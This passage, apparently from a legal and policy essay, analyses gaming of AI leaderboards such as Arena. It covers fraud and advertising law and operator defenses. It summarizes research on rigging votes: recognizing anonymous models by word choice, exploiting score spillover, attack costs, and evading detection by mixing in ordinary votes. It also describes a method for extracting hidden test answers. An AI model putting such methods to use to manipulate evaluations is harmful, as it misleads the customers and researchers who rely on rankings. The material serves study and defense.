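The FTC has also used section 5 against the operator of a ranking. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products, and described its information as "objective," "accurate," and "unbiased," according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Shop Tutors, Inc, d/b/a LendEDU*. The agency alleged that LendEDU sold higher rankings to companies and posted fake positive reviews of its own site. LendEDU settled in 2020 and agreed to pay $350,000, the FTC announced.

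Arena earns money from labs it ranks, but selling evaluations isn't the same as selling places in its ranking. If an AI leaderboard did sell places while claiming to be neutral, the FTC could bring much the same case against it as it brought against LendEDU, without any new law. The LendEDU case is less helpful against a lab that games an honest leaderboard, because the FTC's main complaint was about what the website told its own readers.

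### Recent cases about AI claims

Several FTC cases already concern the kind of number that appears on a leaderboard. Workado advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with more than 98% accuracy, but it was only 53% accurate in testing. In April 2025 the FTC proposed an order that would stop Workado from advertising accuracy without reliable evidence. IntelliVision claimed its facial recognition software had the highest accuracy on the market and no racial or gender bias, and the FTC finalized an order against it in January 2025.

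The FTC has continued to act on claims about AI under its current leadership. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI marketing service they had allegedly misdescribed. It has also pulled back in places. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, because it decided the complaint didn't meet its standards.

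Consumers are suing over AI claims as well. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to people who said it had advertised iPhone AI features before they were ready. The plaintiffs had commissioned a survey that suggested the advertising raised the phone's price by 5.5%, or roughly $2.26 billion across 37 million devices at about $1,110 each. Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tested the estimate. But buyers of a gamed model could use the same method to calculate their losses. If a survey showed that a first-place rank added 5% to a model's price, a business that spent $100,000 on the model could claim about $5,000.

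In a securities case filed in June 2026, shareholders allege that Microsoft boasted about its Copilot products without disclosing, among other problems, that its main in-house AI model "ranked well below competitors on a number of benchmark tests," according to The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors. The shareholders don't accuse Microsoft of gaming the benchmarks.

That part of the case looks difficult because investors can look up many benchmark results themselves. But if a court accepted that benchmark ranks matter to investors, that ruling would help anyone suing a lab that had raised money by promoting a gamed rank.

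### How the laws apply to gaming

The table shows how each law would apply to a lab that advertises its leaderboard result to customers or, for securities fraud, to investors. The entries are predictions that extend older cases to leaderboards, and courts could disagree.

| Law | Substituted model | Selective disclosure | Training on the test | False votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act section 5 | Strong case | Possible, if the claim is misleading without the other scores | Strong if the lab claims general ability, weaker if it quotes only the score | Strong if the lab arranged the votes |
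| FTC fake-review rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Possible, if the lab bought votes and votes count as reviews |
| Lanham Act | Strong, if a rival lost sales | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the lab arranged the votes |
| Wire fraud | Possible, with proof of intent | Unlikely without a direct lie | Possible, with proof of intent | Possible, if the aim was to get money |
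| Securities fraud | Possible, with scienter | Possible for a half-truth | Possible, with scienter | Possible, if the lab knew about the votes |

The clearest violation is advertising a score that a different model earned. Suppose a lab called Alder enters a chatty version of its model on Arena, takes second place, and advertises "Alder 3, ranked No. 2 in the world" while selling a plainer version. Customers would assume that the model on sale had earned the rank. The FTC could act without proving that anyone at Alder meant to mislead them, and the lab in third place could sue for lost sales. Meta raised a similar issue in 2025, when the version of Llama 4 on Arena differed from the one it released.

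A footnote saying that Arena had tested an "experimental version" might not protect Alder. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, decided in 2025 that footnotes didn't adequately qualify Apple's claim that its AI features were "Available Now." The Division's decisions aren't binding, but Apple withdrew the challenged video, and customers suing Apple quoted the findings in their complaint. A rival lab might get a misleading advertisement changed through the Division much sooner than it could win a lawsuit.

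The FTC may also be taking more interest in undisclosed changes to models. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal doesn't cover leaderboards, but if undisclosed steering can deceive customers, selling them a different version of a model from the one that earned the rank can too.

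The law applies less clearly to training on a benchmark's questions, because much depends on the wording of the advertisement. "Scored 95% on HumanEval" may be literally true of a model that has memorized the answers, but "Solves 95% of programming problems" would be false if the model did much worse on new ones, much as Workado's software did worse than advertised. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the lab trained on the questions deliberately, which is an advantage because a lab can collect the questions by accident.

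### True but selected scores

Suppose Alder tests ten versions, sells the one with the highest score, and advertises that score accurately. Customers get the version that earned the score, so Alder is no more deceiving them than a bakery that tries ten recipes and sells the best one.

Luck inflates the highest of ten scores, by about 8 points in the earlier example. This would hardly matter to a customer, because an 8-point lead means winning only about 51 of every 100 battles. But it could move Alder from third place to first, and buyers might care a lot about an advertisement saying "No. 1". A court would have to decide whether the rank can be important to buyers when the difference in quality behind it is so small.

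The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners, offers some support for a claim against Alder. The agency alleged that Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design a supposedly independent test and had removed negative findings from the report. Alder's hiding of nine lower scores is somewhat similar, but those scores belong to versions it never sold, while the findings Evolv allegedly removed were about a product it was selling.

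Investors would have a similar problem. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Alder would probably be safe if it told investors only its score, but in much more trouble if it said its new model had taken first place "on the first attempt".

### False votes and harm to rivals

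False votes are the hardest kind of gaming for these laws to reach, because the people who cast them often aren't selling anything. If Alder hired 500 people to vote for its model and then advertised its rank, section 5 would clearly apply. The fake-review rule might also apply, with much larger penalties. But that rule was written for evaluations that appear on a website, whereas Arena's leaderboard displays a score calculated from many votes. A court might decide that a single click in an anonymous battle isn't a consumer review.

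Carla, who cast false votes to win a bet on Kalshi, could face wire fraud charges as well as a CFTC case. She deceived Arena to take other traders' money, so the Ninth Circuit's rule could again be an obstacle. Prosecutors there would probably argue that she also deceived the traders, who were relying on the ranking to be genuine.

Fraud and advertising law mostly doesn't cover a fan who writes a script to push his favorite model up the ranking, because he makes no claim to customers, takes nobody's money and has no investors. Alder might even advertise the inflated rank without knowing about him. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, so it could in theory object to the advertisement, but Alder would have a good answer if it had accurately quoted a published ranking and had no reason to doubt it.

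This gap is awkward for anyone who wants to apply Fischel and Ross's argument to leaderboards. They accepted that fictitious trades were fraudulent, and a false vote is probably Arena's closest equivalent. But under the laws above, a false vote matters mainly when someone uses it to sell a product, raise money or win a bet.

Rivals have even less protection. Suppose employees of another lab vote against Alder's model whenever they recognize it, and Alder drops from first place to second. The Lanham Act covers false claims about a competitor's product as well as a company's own, but only in advertising or promotion, and a vote between two unnamed models is neither. Alder could sue if the other lab later advertised its own rank, but it would have to show that the advertisements, rather than the news coverage or a better competing product, reduced its sales.

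If anonymous strangers cast the votes and nobody advertised the result, Alder would have no one to sue under the Lanham Act. It might try a state-law claim for interference with its business, but it would first have to identify the voters, and only Arena has the records that could help. Alder's quickest remedy would be to ask Arena to remove the votes.

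## The case for leaving the problem to leaderboard operators

Arena could discard the votes against Alder in an afternoon, without identifying the voters or proving what they intended. Speed is one reason to leave gaming for the operators to handle. Another is that a gamed score can be seen as a faulty measurement, which calls for a better test and stricter rules for taking it. Arena and the researchers who study leaderboards mostly discuss remedies of this kind, though they don't argue against legal intervention.

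### Keeping out false votes

Arena's defenses against false votes include bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and checks for suspicious users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study by researchers who worked with Arena on its security, reports that the site was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Together these measures make an attack considerably more expensive.

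Each defense works against a different kind of cheating. A bot check blocks a script but not a person voting by hand. A rate limit slows that person down. If Arena allowed 100 votes a day, and the model they wanted to help appeared in one battle out of 20, they could vote for it only about five times a day.

Arena's other checks rely on logins to link each person's votes. If a model normally wins half its battles, an honest voter would choose it 20 times out of 20 about once in a million, so an account that did this would look suspicious. But a cheat who casts one vote from each of 20 accounts leaves no account that looks odd. Arena allows each person only one account, a rule that is hard to enforce against someone with 20 email addresses.

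Filters also discard honest votes by mistake. Someone who really prefers Claude's answers can look much like Carla, who votes for a model because she has bet on it. A stricter filter removes more false votes but also more honest ones. Arena can't describe its filters in detail without helping cheats avoid them, so outsiders have no good way to check how often it discards honest votes.

### Rules for the companies

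None of this stops a lab from entering a special version of its model. When Meta did so with Llama 4 in April 2025, Arena responded within days, whereas the Samsung lawsuit took years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the version Meta had actually released, and promised to tighten its rules. But it imposed no fine, and Meta had already received the publicity.

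*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, sets tighter rules. Arena lists only models that people around the world can download, pay to connect to their own software, or use through a service such as ChatGPT. It makes an exception for models that companies release early on Arena itself, but the company must publicly commit to a general release within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

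| What the company does | What Arena does |
|---|---|
| Releases a model that differs from the early version | Removes it until Arena can test it again |
| Misses the two-week deadline | Removes it until Arena can test it again |
| Withdraws access within 30 days | Removes it until Arena can test it again |
| Asks to stop the test of a public model | Refuses, and publishes the score |
| Withdraws an unreleased model partway through | Allows it, and publishes nothing |

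The written confirmation could also help in court. Some LIBOR prosecutions failed partly because the banks had answered a loose question. Whether two models are identical is a precise question, so if a lab lies about it in writing, a prosecutor or customer can point to a clear false statement.

Arena seems to have removed one loophole more quietly. The April 30 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company choose the system prompt, a set of background instructions, for its public model's test. A prompt that asked for long, friendly answers might win votes without any change to the model. The current policy omits that permission but doesn't expressly forbid the practice.

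The rules on selective disclosure are much weaker. A company may test several unreleased versions under codenames, and Arena gives the results only to that company. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

Arena deals with the problem mainly by labeling scores. In its 2025 reply to the study by Singh and colleagues, Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in pre-release testing at once, it would mark a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. Under its current policy, Arena marks a score "preliminary" until there are "enough" fresh votes, regardless of how many versions the company tested. The current policy covers more models but no longer sets a specific number of votes that Arena can be held to.

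The label makes sense because new votes dilute a lucky early score. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions had a score about 8 points too high, with a margin of error of ±10 from roughly 4,600 votes. Another 4,600 votes after release would cut the error to about 4 points, and nearly 14,000 would cut it to 2. Arena could remove the error at once by discarding the votes cast before release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards to votes cast on or after July 1.

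Publishing the score of every version would let readers judge how much of the best score was luck. A fair objection is that nobody can buy the discarded versions, and labs might stop testing in public if every failure were publicized. Arena could compromise by publishing only how many versions each company tested. If the margin of error were the same, readers would then know that the best score among 27 equally good versions was probably about 10 points too high.

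### Secret questions and audit trails

Operators of static benchmarks can keep their questions secret so that labs can't train on them. This protection is imperfect because every submission leaks some information about the hidden test, as Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, an account of how they designed two leaderboards for search software.

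Suppose a test has 1,000 secret yes-or-no questions, and the leaderboard shows each entry's score. A developer submits 100 sets of random guesses. He reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so a set that scored 48% now scores 52%. Then he answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets. His final entry will get about 60% right, although he has never seen a question and would get only half right on a new test. The operator can prevent this by limiting the number of entries, hiding scores until the contest ends, or replacing the questions.

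Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for a single rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail."

His main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and that labs then repeatedly quoted in product launches. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. Some of its tests rejected correct solutions for not using a name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for behavior that the task didn't specify. Some of the answers were also probably in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI found that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

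Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what the operator did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the operator should give a separate score for that part.

The second score can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A leads model B on the headline score, solving 350 of 500 tasks to B's 340, but auditors find that 150 of the tasks are broken. On the 350 working tasks, B leads by 252 to 230.

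These broken tasks are probably the best evidence for treating bad scores as a measurement problem. The errors could easily have put the wrong model first, and a law against manipulation would have been useless because there is no sign that anyone broke the tasks on purpose.

But nobody has to follow Ganhotra's rule. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without listing which tasks were faulty. Labs have admitted signs of memorization in footnotes and kept advertising the scores. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal test that outsiders can't examine. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to internal tests, but it would work only if customers and journalists ignored scores published without a record.

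Arena has published its ranking software and a fraction of its data, and says that this allows anyone to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use this material to check the arithmetic, but they would need more than a sample of the data to check which votes Arena threw out and whether it was right to do so.

An audit also cannot turn a poor test into a good one. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry knows much more about raising scores than about building meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

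### What Arena can do to a cheat

Anyone who uses Arena agrees to a contract, the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026). It prohibits manipulating the rankings, including by "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", and paying or accepting money for votes. It also prohibits users from automating their access or opening a second account.

These terms cover people whom fraud and advertising law mostly misses. A fan who writes a script to vote for his favorite model breaks at least two of Arena's rules, and a rival lab's employees break one if they vote against Alder's model in bad faith. Arena doesn't have to show that the ranking moved or that anyone relied on it.

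Arena can suspend a cheater without notice, remove his submissions and bar him from registering again. It can also refer him to the authorities and give them his account details, which would supply the half of the evidence against Carla that Kalshi doesn't have. The cheater must also compensate Arena for losses that his violation causes.

Recovering that money would be harder. Arena would have to find the cheat and prove how much his votes had cost it, and most disputes have to go to private arbitration. Someone who only visited the site might also argue that he never agreed to the terms, and American courts are often reluctant to enforce online terms that a visitor had no clear chance to see and accept. A cheat with a few false email addresses would realistically lose only some accounts and votes.

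The word "excessive" is a problem for honest users because Arena tells them in its FAQ that they are welcome to vote as often as they like. David, who casts 300 sincere votes the night before his bet settles, couldn't know from these two documents whether he was breaking the rules. Arena can also end anyone's access for no reason, so he would have little basis for a complaint.

The contract protects Arena much better than it protects anyone else. A rival lab or a bettor who lost money because of false votes probably cannot enforce it against the cheat. If a user sued Arena for failing to catch the cheat, the terms would generally limit the claim to $100 unless the user had paid Arena more than that in the previous three months.

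### Arena's customers and its critics

Leaving enforcement to Arena means trusting a company that sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. Annualized revenue from this service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin. Customers pay for what they use, so a large lab unhappy with its treatment could quickly cut its spending. Arena also has no direct competitor. Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by crowd votes, closed in March 2026.

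At launch, LMArena promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to keep the leaderboard free. It made a similar claim when it announced its October 2026 funding, saying the world needed a neutral third party to test AI, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

Arena has a good commercial reason to keep its word. Sacra argues that the business works only if buyers believe that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard. A single proven case of favoritism could cost Arena far more than one customer's fees. But this threat deters only favoritism that people are likely to discover. It also gives Arena a reason to stay quiet when it finds that someone has gamed the leaderboard, since announcing it would cast doubt on its other scores.

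Arena's criticism of Meta in April 2025 is the best evidence that it will stand up to a powerful lab. But Arena began selling evaluations five months later, so the criticism is weak evidence of how it would treat a lab that was paying it.

A change Arena made on September 30, 2026, is harder to interpret. Its "steerability" score for AI agents had measured how well a model fixed mistakes after a user corrected it, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena explained that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections, and it changed the score to reflect that advantage. The reasoning is sound, and Arena published it. But the change helped the most advanced models, whose makers are probably among Arena's biggest customers, and outsiders can't see which alternatives Arena rejected.

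Kalshi is in a similar position because it earns money from the traders it polices. But the CFTC can punish Kalshi for failing to monitor its markets, and Kalshi reported George Santos to the agency after investigating his trades. No regulator has that kind of authority over Arena's leaderboard. Arena would usually break no law if it ignored a complaint about false votes or deleted the records.

Critics of Arena often have commercial interests. Surge AI, for example, sells human evaluation of AI models, and Arena's chief executive has named it as one of the companies competing with Arena "for the same dollar". Surge accuses Arena of relying on careless volunteers who glance at two answers and reward length, bold headings and emojis. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a nine-inch round cake pan was the same size as a nine-by-thirteen-inch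 rectangular one.

The cake pan answer is wrong regardless of Surge's interest, but the 52% figure should be read with care. A coin toss would have disagreed with Surge about half the time, so the figure implies that Arena's votes are worthless as a guide to the better answer. Voters aren't choosing at random, though, because that would give all the models nearly the same score, and the scores differ. Their choices may well have more to do with style than accuracy.

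A careless voter isn't trying to move the ranking, so careless votes aren't false votes, and manipulation law and Arena's terms would do little about them. Arena could ask voters to explain their choices or give more weight to votes from people who catch planted errors, but both would slow voting and probably reduce the number of votes.

### Why courts seldom overrule a ranking

A company that thinks an operator has ranked it unfairly will find it hard to sue. The best-known example is a case against Gartner, a research firm whose "Magic Quadrant" reports sort technology vendors into four groups, from Leader down to Niche.

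ZL Technologies sold software for storing and searching company email. Gartner had placed it in the Niche group every year since 2005 and its competitor Symantec among the Leaders. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted ZL's claims that its software searched more than a thousand times as fast as Symantec's and that Gartner hadn't spent a minute testing either product. ZL also said the ranking had lost it many sales. Oracle, which tried to resell ZL's software, complained of getting "Gartnered" when customers refused even to look at the product.

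The court dismissed the case that November but let ZL revise part of its complaint. The judge dismissed the revised version too, Research Live (2010) reported, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011). The First Amendment protects opinions, so ZL could win only if a reasonable person could take the ranking as a statement of objective fact. The judges considered the general tone of the reports, whether Gartner had used figurative or exaggerated language, and whether anyone could prove the ranking true or false. Gartner described its rankings as opinions and based them on qualities such as "completeness of vision". Only one of its 15 criteria directly concerned the product. The judges concluded that nobody could prove whether ZL was a Niche Player.

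The appeals court's decision isn't binding precedent, but courts have ruled the same way in other cases. Techdirt's *Yes, Gartner Is Free To Pick Which Companies Fit* notes that courts had quickly dismissed similar suits over Google's search rankings. More recently, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Ninth Circuit ruled for IPVM, a review site that had criticized a supposed fever-detection device.

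This protection lets Arena remove a model that it believes broke the rules without much fear that the lab will sue it for defamation. It would also make it hard for a lab to challenge a decision that Arena had made carelessly or to please a customer.

Arena may be easier to sue than Gartner was, however. "This is the best model" is an opinion, and so is the decision to correct for long answers. But a court could check a statement that a model scored 1,526 under a published formula. If Arena secretly deleted a lab's honest wins and presented the result as a count of users' votes, it would have trouble calling the number an opinion.

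ZL also accused Gartner of false advertising under the Lanham Act. The district court rejected that claim partly because Gartner and ZL weren't competitors, but the Supreme Court has since dropped the requirement that the parties compete. The judge suggested in a footnote that the case might have been more like earlier successful ones if Gartner had acted for one of ZL's competitors, though he had "grave doubts" that ZL could truthfully claim this. A lab that believed Arena had favored a paying customer would presumably make a similar argument.

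The court treated Gartner's claim that its research was "independent and objective" as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to be false. A court might treat Arena's claim to be neutral the same way. Arena's promise to use the same method for every public model is more specific, and a lab could prove it false by showing that Arena had treated a customer's model differently. The evidence would be in Arena's deleted votes and private test results, which the lab could demand to see only after a judge had let the case go ahead.

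## Whether false votes are like wash trades

Outsiders can't count the false votes that Arena catches or the ones it misses. Several research teams have instead rebuilt its leaderboard offline from votes it released, then changed some votes or added false ones. Their results help in judging how closely a false vote resembles a wash trade, a sham sale in which one person is both buyer and seller.

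### Two experiments on offline copies of Arena

Anyone who wants to vote for a particular model has to know which answer it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a simple program trained to recognize a model by its choice of words, using answers from 22 models to the same prompts. When about half the answers came from the target model, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. It was right about 70% of the time when it used only the length of the answers.

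The team then simulated an attacker who voted for one model whenever the program recognized it and skipped every other battle. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Near the bottom of the table, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes lifted one model four places.

These figures leave out most of the attacker's work. Arena picks the models, so he had to go through about 45,000 battles to cast those 696 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a use for the battles he skipped. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models also shifts the scores of other models. Suppose Alder's model has often faced a model called Birch. If someone votes for Birch against a third model, Birch's score rises. Alder's past results against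 Birch then look more impressive, so Alder's score rises a little too.

Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They added 20,000 votes to help models that started at about 92nd place on average. Voting only in a model's own battles raised it about four places, and voting in every battle raised it about ten. A model that appeared in none of the new battles still gained five or six places. They report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank, but their main comparison used 20,000 to help models far from first place.

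*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in elections. It explains that Arena's formula behaves like the Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below them. Supporters of one candidate can hurt a close rival by ranking a hopeless candidate above that rival. Researchers have documented voters doing this in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

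Neither experiment shows whether an attack would work on Arena today. Both used votes from no later than January 2025, and by November 2026 Arena listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes on its text ranking. If Arena picked models evenly, each would appear in about one battle in 214, but new models tend to appear more often. Arena has also added defenses since the experiments. In a note printed with the first study, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, though the Reddit user's claim came later.

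It is also unclear how easily an attacker could recognize today's models. Min and colleagues' program identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 real answers from Arena, but they tested only three models. Fleisig and colleagues' simpler methods identified models with downloadable weights with over 80% precision, but precision was only about 40% to 50% for proprietary models, which hold most of the top places. Attackers could probably recognize models in Arena's image rankings too, since *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators leave recognizable traces in their pictures.

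### How few votes decide first place

First place can depend on a handful of votes even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In each, a user had preferred an answer from a model ranked below 40th to one from GPT-4-1106-preview.

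*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used the same votes and found that reversing three or adding nine would also change the leader. A real attacker would need more votes, because a computer chose these for their influence. He can't delete other people's votes or choose which models he is shown.

Arena, however, can delete votes. A filter that removed those two would have changed the leader of this dataset, even if no one had intended it.

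The result also shows how close the top two models were. For places further down the table, Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied a stricter test that required one model to overtake another by more than their margins of error. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Readers who look at Arena's margins of error are therefore harder to mislead than those who look only at the order. Bettors don't have that protection because their contracts pay out on even the smallest lead.

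Expert judges may produce steadier rankings. On MT-Bench, where experts graded answers to 80 carefully written questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a bigger gap between the top two could explain part of the difference.

The number of votes needed to move a leaderboard grows only in proportion to its total votes. In a set of about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues could raise many models two or three places with under 2,000 strategic votes. At the same ratio, it would take as many as 185,000 to do this on Arena, which has 9.2 million votes.

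This is a poor guide to the risk for a new model, which has few votes. A model could join the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes under the policy that Arena (2026) updated in April. By the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, 100 extra wins against evenly matched opponents would raise such a model's score by about 32 points, nearly the gap between first and fifteenth place in November.

### How well defenses worked in tests

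| Defense | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that keep giving the same response | Min and colleagues | Removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every battle without his model |
| Flag accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern | *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*; Min and colleagues | Caught attackers who voted at random in other battles, but missed those who copied the public ranking |
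| Publish slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copy them stand out | *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | Caught more attackers as the alterations grew, but made the ranking less accurate |
| Discard surprising results | Min and colleagues | Cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven |
| Give more weight to wins by stronger models | Fleisig and colleagues | Cut the largest gain from entering copies of models from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain |

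Attackers can adapt to most of these. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

More basically, discarding surprising results removes honest votes too. The strictest version of the filter ignored every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning lost. If honest voters preferred one model to another in 72 of 100 battles, the filter would discard the other 28 votes and leave the stronger model with a perfect record.

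The same filter would also catch few false votes at the top of the leaderboard, where the rewards for cheating are greatest. When *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) appeared, Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, so a win for either would not be surprising enough to discard.

A defense can still be worthwhile if it makes cheating expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* breaks down an attacker's costs like this:

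total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of battles × cost per battle) + cost of the recognition program

If Arena has no defenses, the attacker needs only one account and battles are almost free, so he pays little more than the $440 cost of building the program. If Arena ignored repeated prompts, he would have to prepare the program for a new prompt each time, at about $2.20 per battle. The 45,000 battles in the earlier example would then cost about $99,000. Ignoring repeated prompts would do much less to stop a lab from promoting its own model, because the lab can check an answer against its own records or hide a mark in the text.

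### Comparing a false vote with a wash trade

The researchers don't discuss wash trades, and no court seems to have compared them with votes on a leaderboard. The closest similarity is common control, where one person runs several accounts. When Ana sold shares to herself, the record showed two traders. Someone who votes from 50 accounts likewise makes one person's opinion look like the opinions of 50 people.

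The comparison with wash trades also reveals a kind of cheating that the definition of a false vote misses. Suppose a man votes from 50 accounts but always picks the answer he prefers. Every vote is sincere, but together they would mislead readers of the leaderboard about how many people share his taste.

Election law makes a similar distinction. Voting twice is generally a crime, but voting for a candidate who isn't your favorite is legal and often sensible. Arena has reason to be stricter about insincere votes, because its voters are supposed to report which answer they found better, whereas voters in an election choose an outcome.

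Common control works a little differently on Arena, though. Ana's trade was empty because she was on both sides of it, but the man with 50 accounts controls neither of the models he judges.

When two models from the same lab meet in a battle, the lab is on both sides, and it can benefit from entering several models. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model could raise another model by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more usual. But the votes in such battles can be honest, and large labs have ordinary reasons to enter several models. Google's models, for example, held the first three places in November 2026. A ban on being on both sides would therefore punish normal behavior.

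False votes also create a different false appearance. Wash trades make a market look busier than it is, while false votes misrepresent which answers users preferred. The battle is still real, since both models did answer the prompt. False votes do inflate a model's vote count, and 1,000 of them would narrow the margin of error on a score based on 4,273 votes from about ±10.4 to ±9.4. But few people choose a chatbot for its vote count, because they care more about which answers users preferred.

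The comparison between false votes and wash trades fails when it comes to risk. Ana's trade looks suspicious because honest traders put money at risk and she didn't. Honest voters on Arena risk nothing either, so a lack of risk can't distinguish them from cheats.

The purpose requirement carries over more easily. Section 9(a)(1) doesn't require a profit, so an equivalent rule for votes could cover a fan who gains nothing from his model's success. But the rule would have to rely on purpose much more heavily, because a single false vote looks exactly like an honest one. With a wash trade, ownership records can show that the same person was on both sides, which is good evidence of her purpose.

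### Why a false vote is closer to a false LIBOR submission

A false vote is closer to a false input to a financial benchmark than to a wash trade. Ana's wash trade earned her nothing until a stranger believed the price and bought her shares. A false vote affects the score even if nobody believes it, because the formula counts it along with the honest votes unless Arena's filters catch it. LIBOR's calculation included Deutsche Bank's 4.295% in much the same way, as did the Spotify chart with the fake streams that distorted it.

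Min and colleagues' main finding is that a vote on Arena can change the ranking of a model that wasn't in the battle. This strengthens the comparison, because a LIBOR submission that the agent discarded could still move the average.

But LIBOR's calculation dropped the highest and lowest figures that banks submitted each day. The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no such step, so the two surprising losses that kept GPT-4-1106-preview out of first place counted in full.

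A law based on false inputs would also give courts a simpler question to decide. They would ask whether the voter really preferred the answer she chose, much as the UK Supreme Court wanted juries to ask whether LIBOR submitters believed their own figures. It wouldn't matter who owned the models or whether the site looked busier than it was.

Carla, the bettor, would find this question harder than the LIBOR traders did, because she thought the answer she voted against was plainly better. But when two answers are about equally good, she is as free as the traders were to choose the profitable one, and this may happen often when leading models are compared.

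A ban on false inputs alone wouldn't cover someone who votes sincerely from 50 accounts, unless it treated each account as a claim to be a different person. The draft ban described earlier could still apply to him under its second rule, which covers other ways of manipulating a score. Wash-trade law's underlying idea that one person shouldn't pose as several is worth keeping for such cases.

### Hard cases

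Suppose 50 of Alder's employees vote on Arena and honestly prefer their own model's answers because they spent a year shaping it to their taste. Their votes are not false, just as employees can buy their employer's shares without making a wash trade.

Still, these employees may recognize their own work even though Arena hides the models' names. An honest bias would have little effect. If they cast 100 votes in battles between evenly matched models and chose Alder's 60 times, a model with 4,273 votes would gain less than 2 points.

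Arena could reasonably keep Alder's models out of battles for anyone who logs in with an Alder email address. Calling the employees' votes fraud would go too far. But if a manager told them to vote for Alder regardless of the other answer, the votes would be false, and Alder would have organized them.

A fan who recognizes Claude's style is harder to judge. His vote for Claude is honest if he likes its answer better, false if he prefers the other one, and careless if he assumes Claude is always better and reads neither. Arena's records look the same in every case, so one vote would rarely be enough to catch anyone under a law that punished only false votes.

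Another fan might choose his questions strategically. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding battles in whichever language suited a model best. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th with battles in Hungarian, and as few as 500 extra battles changed some models' ranks. The researchers don't know of any existing protection against this.

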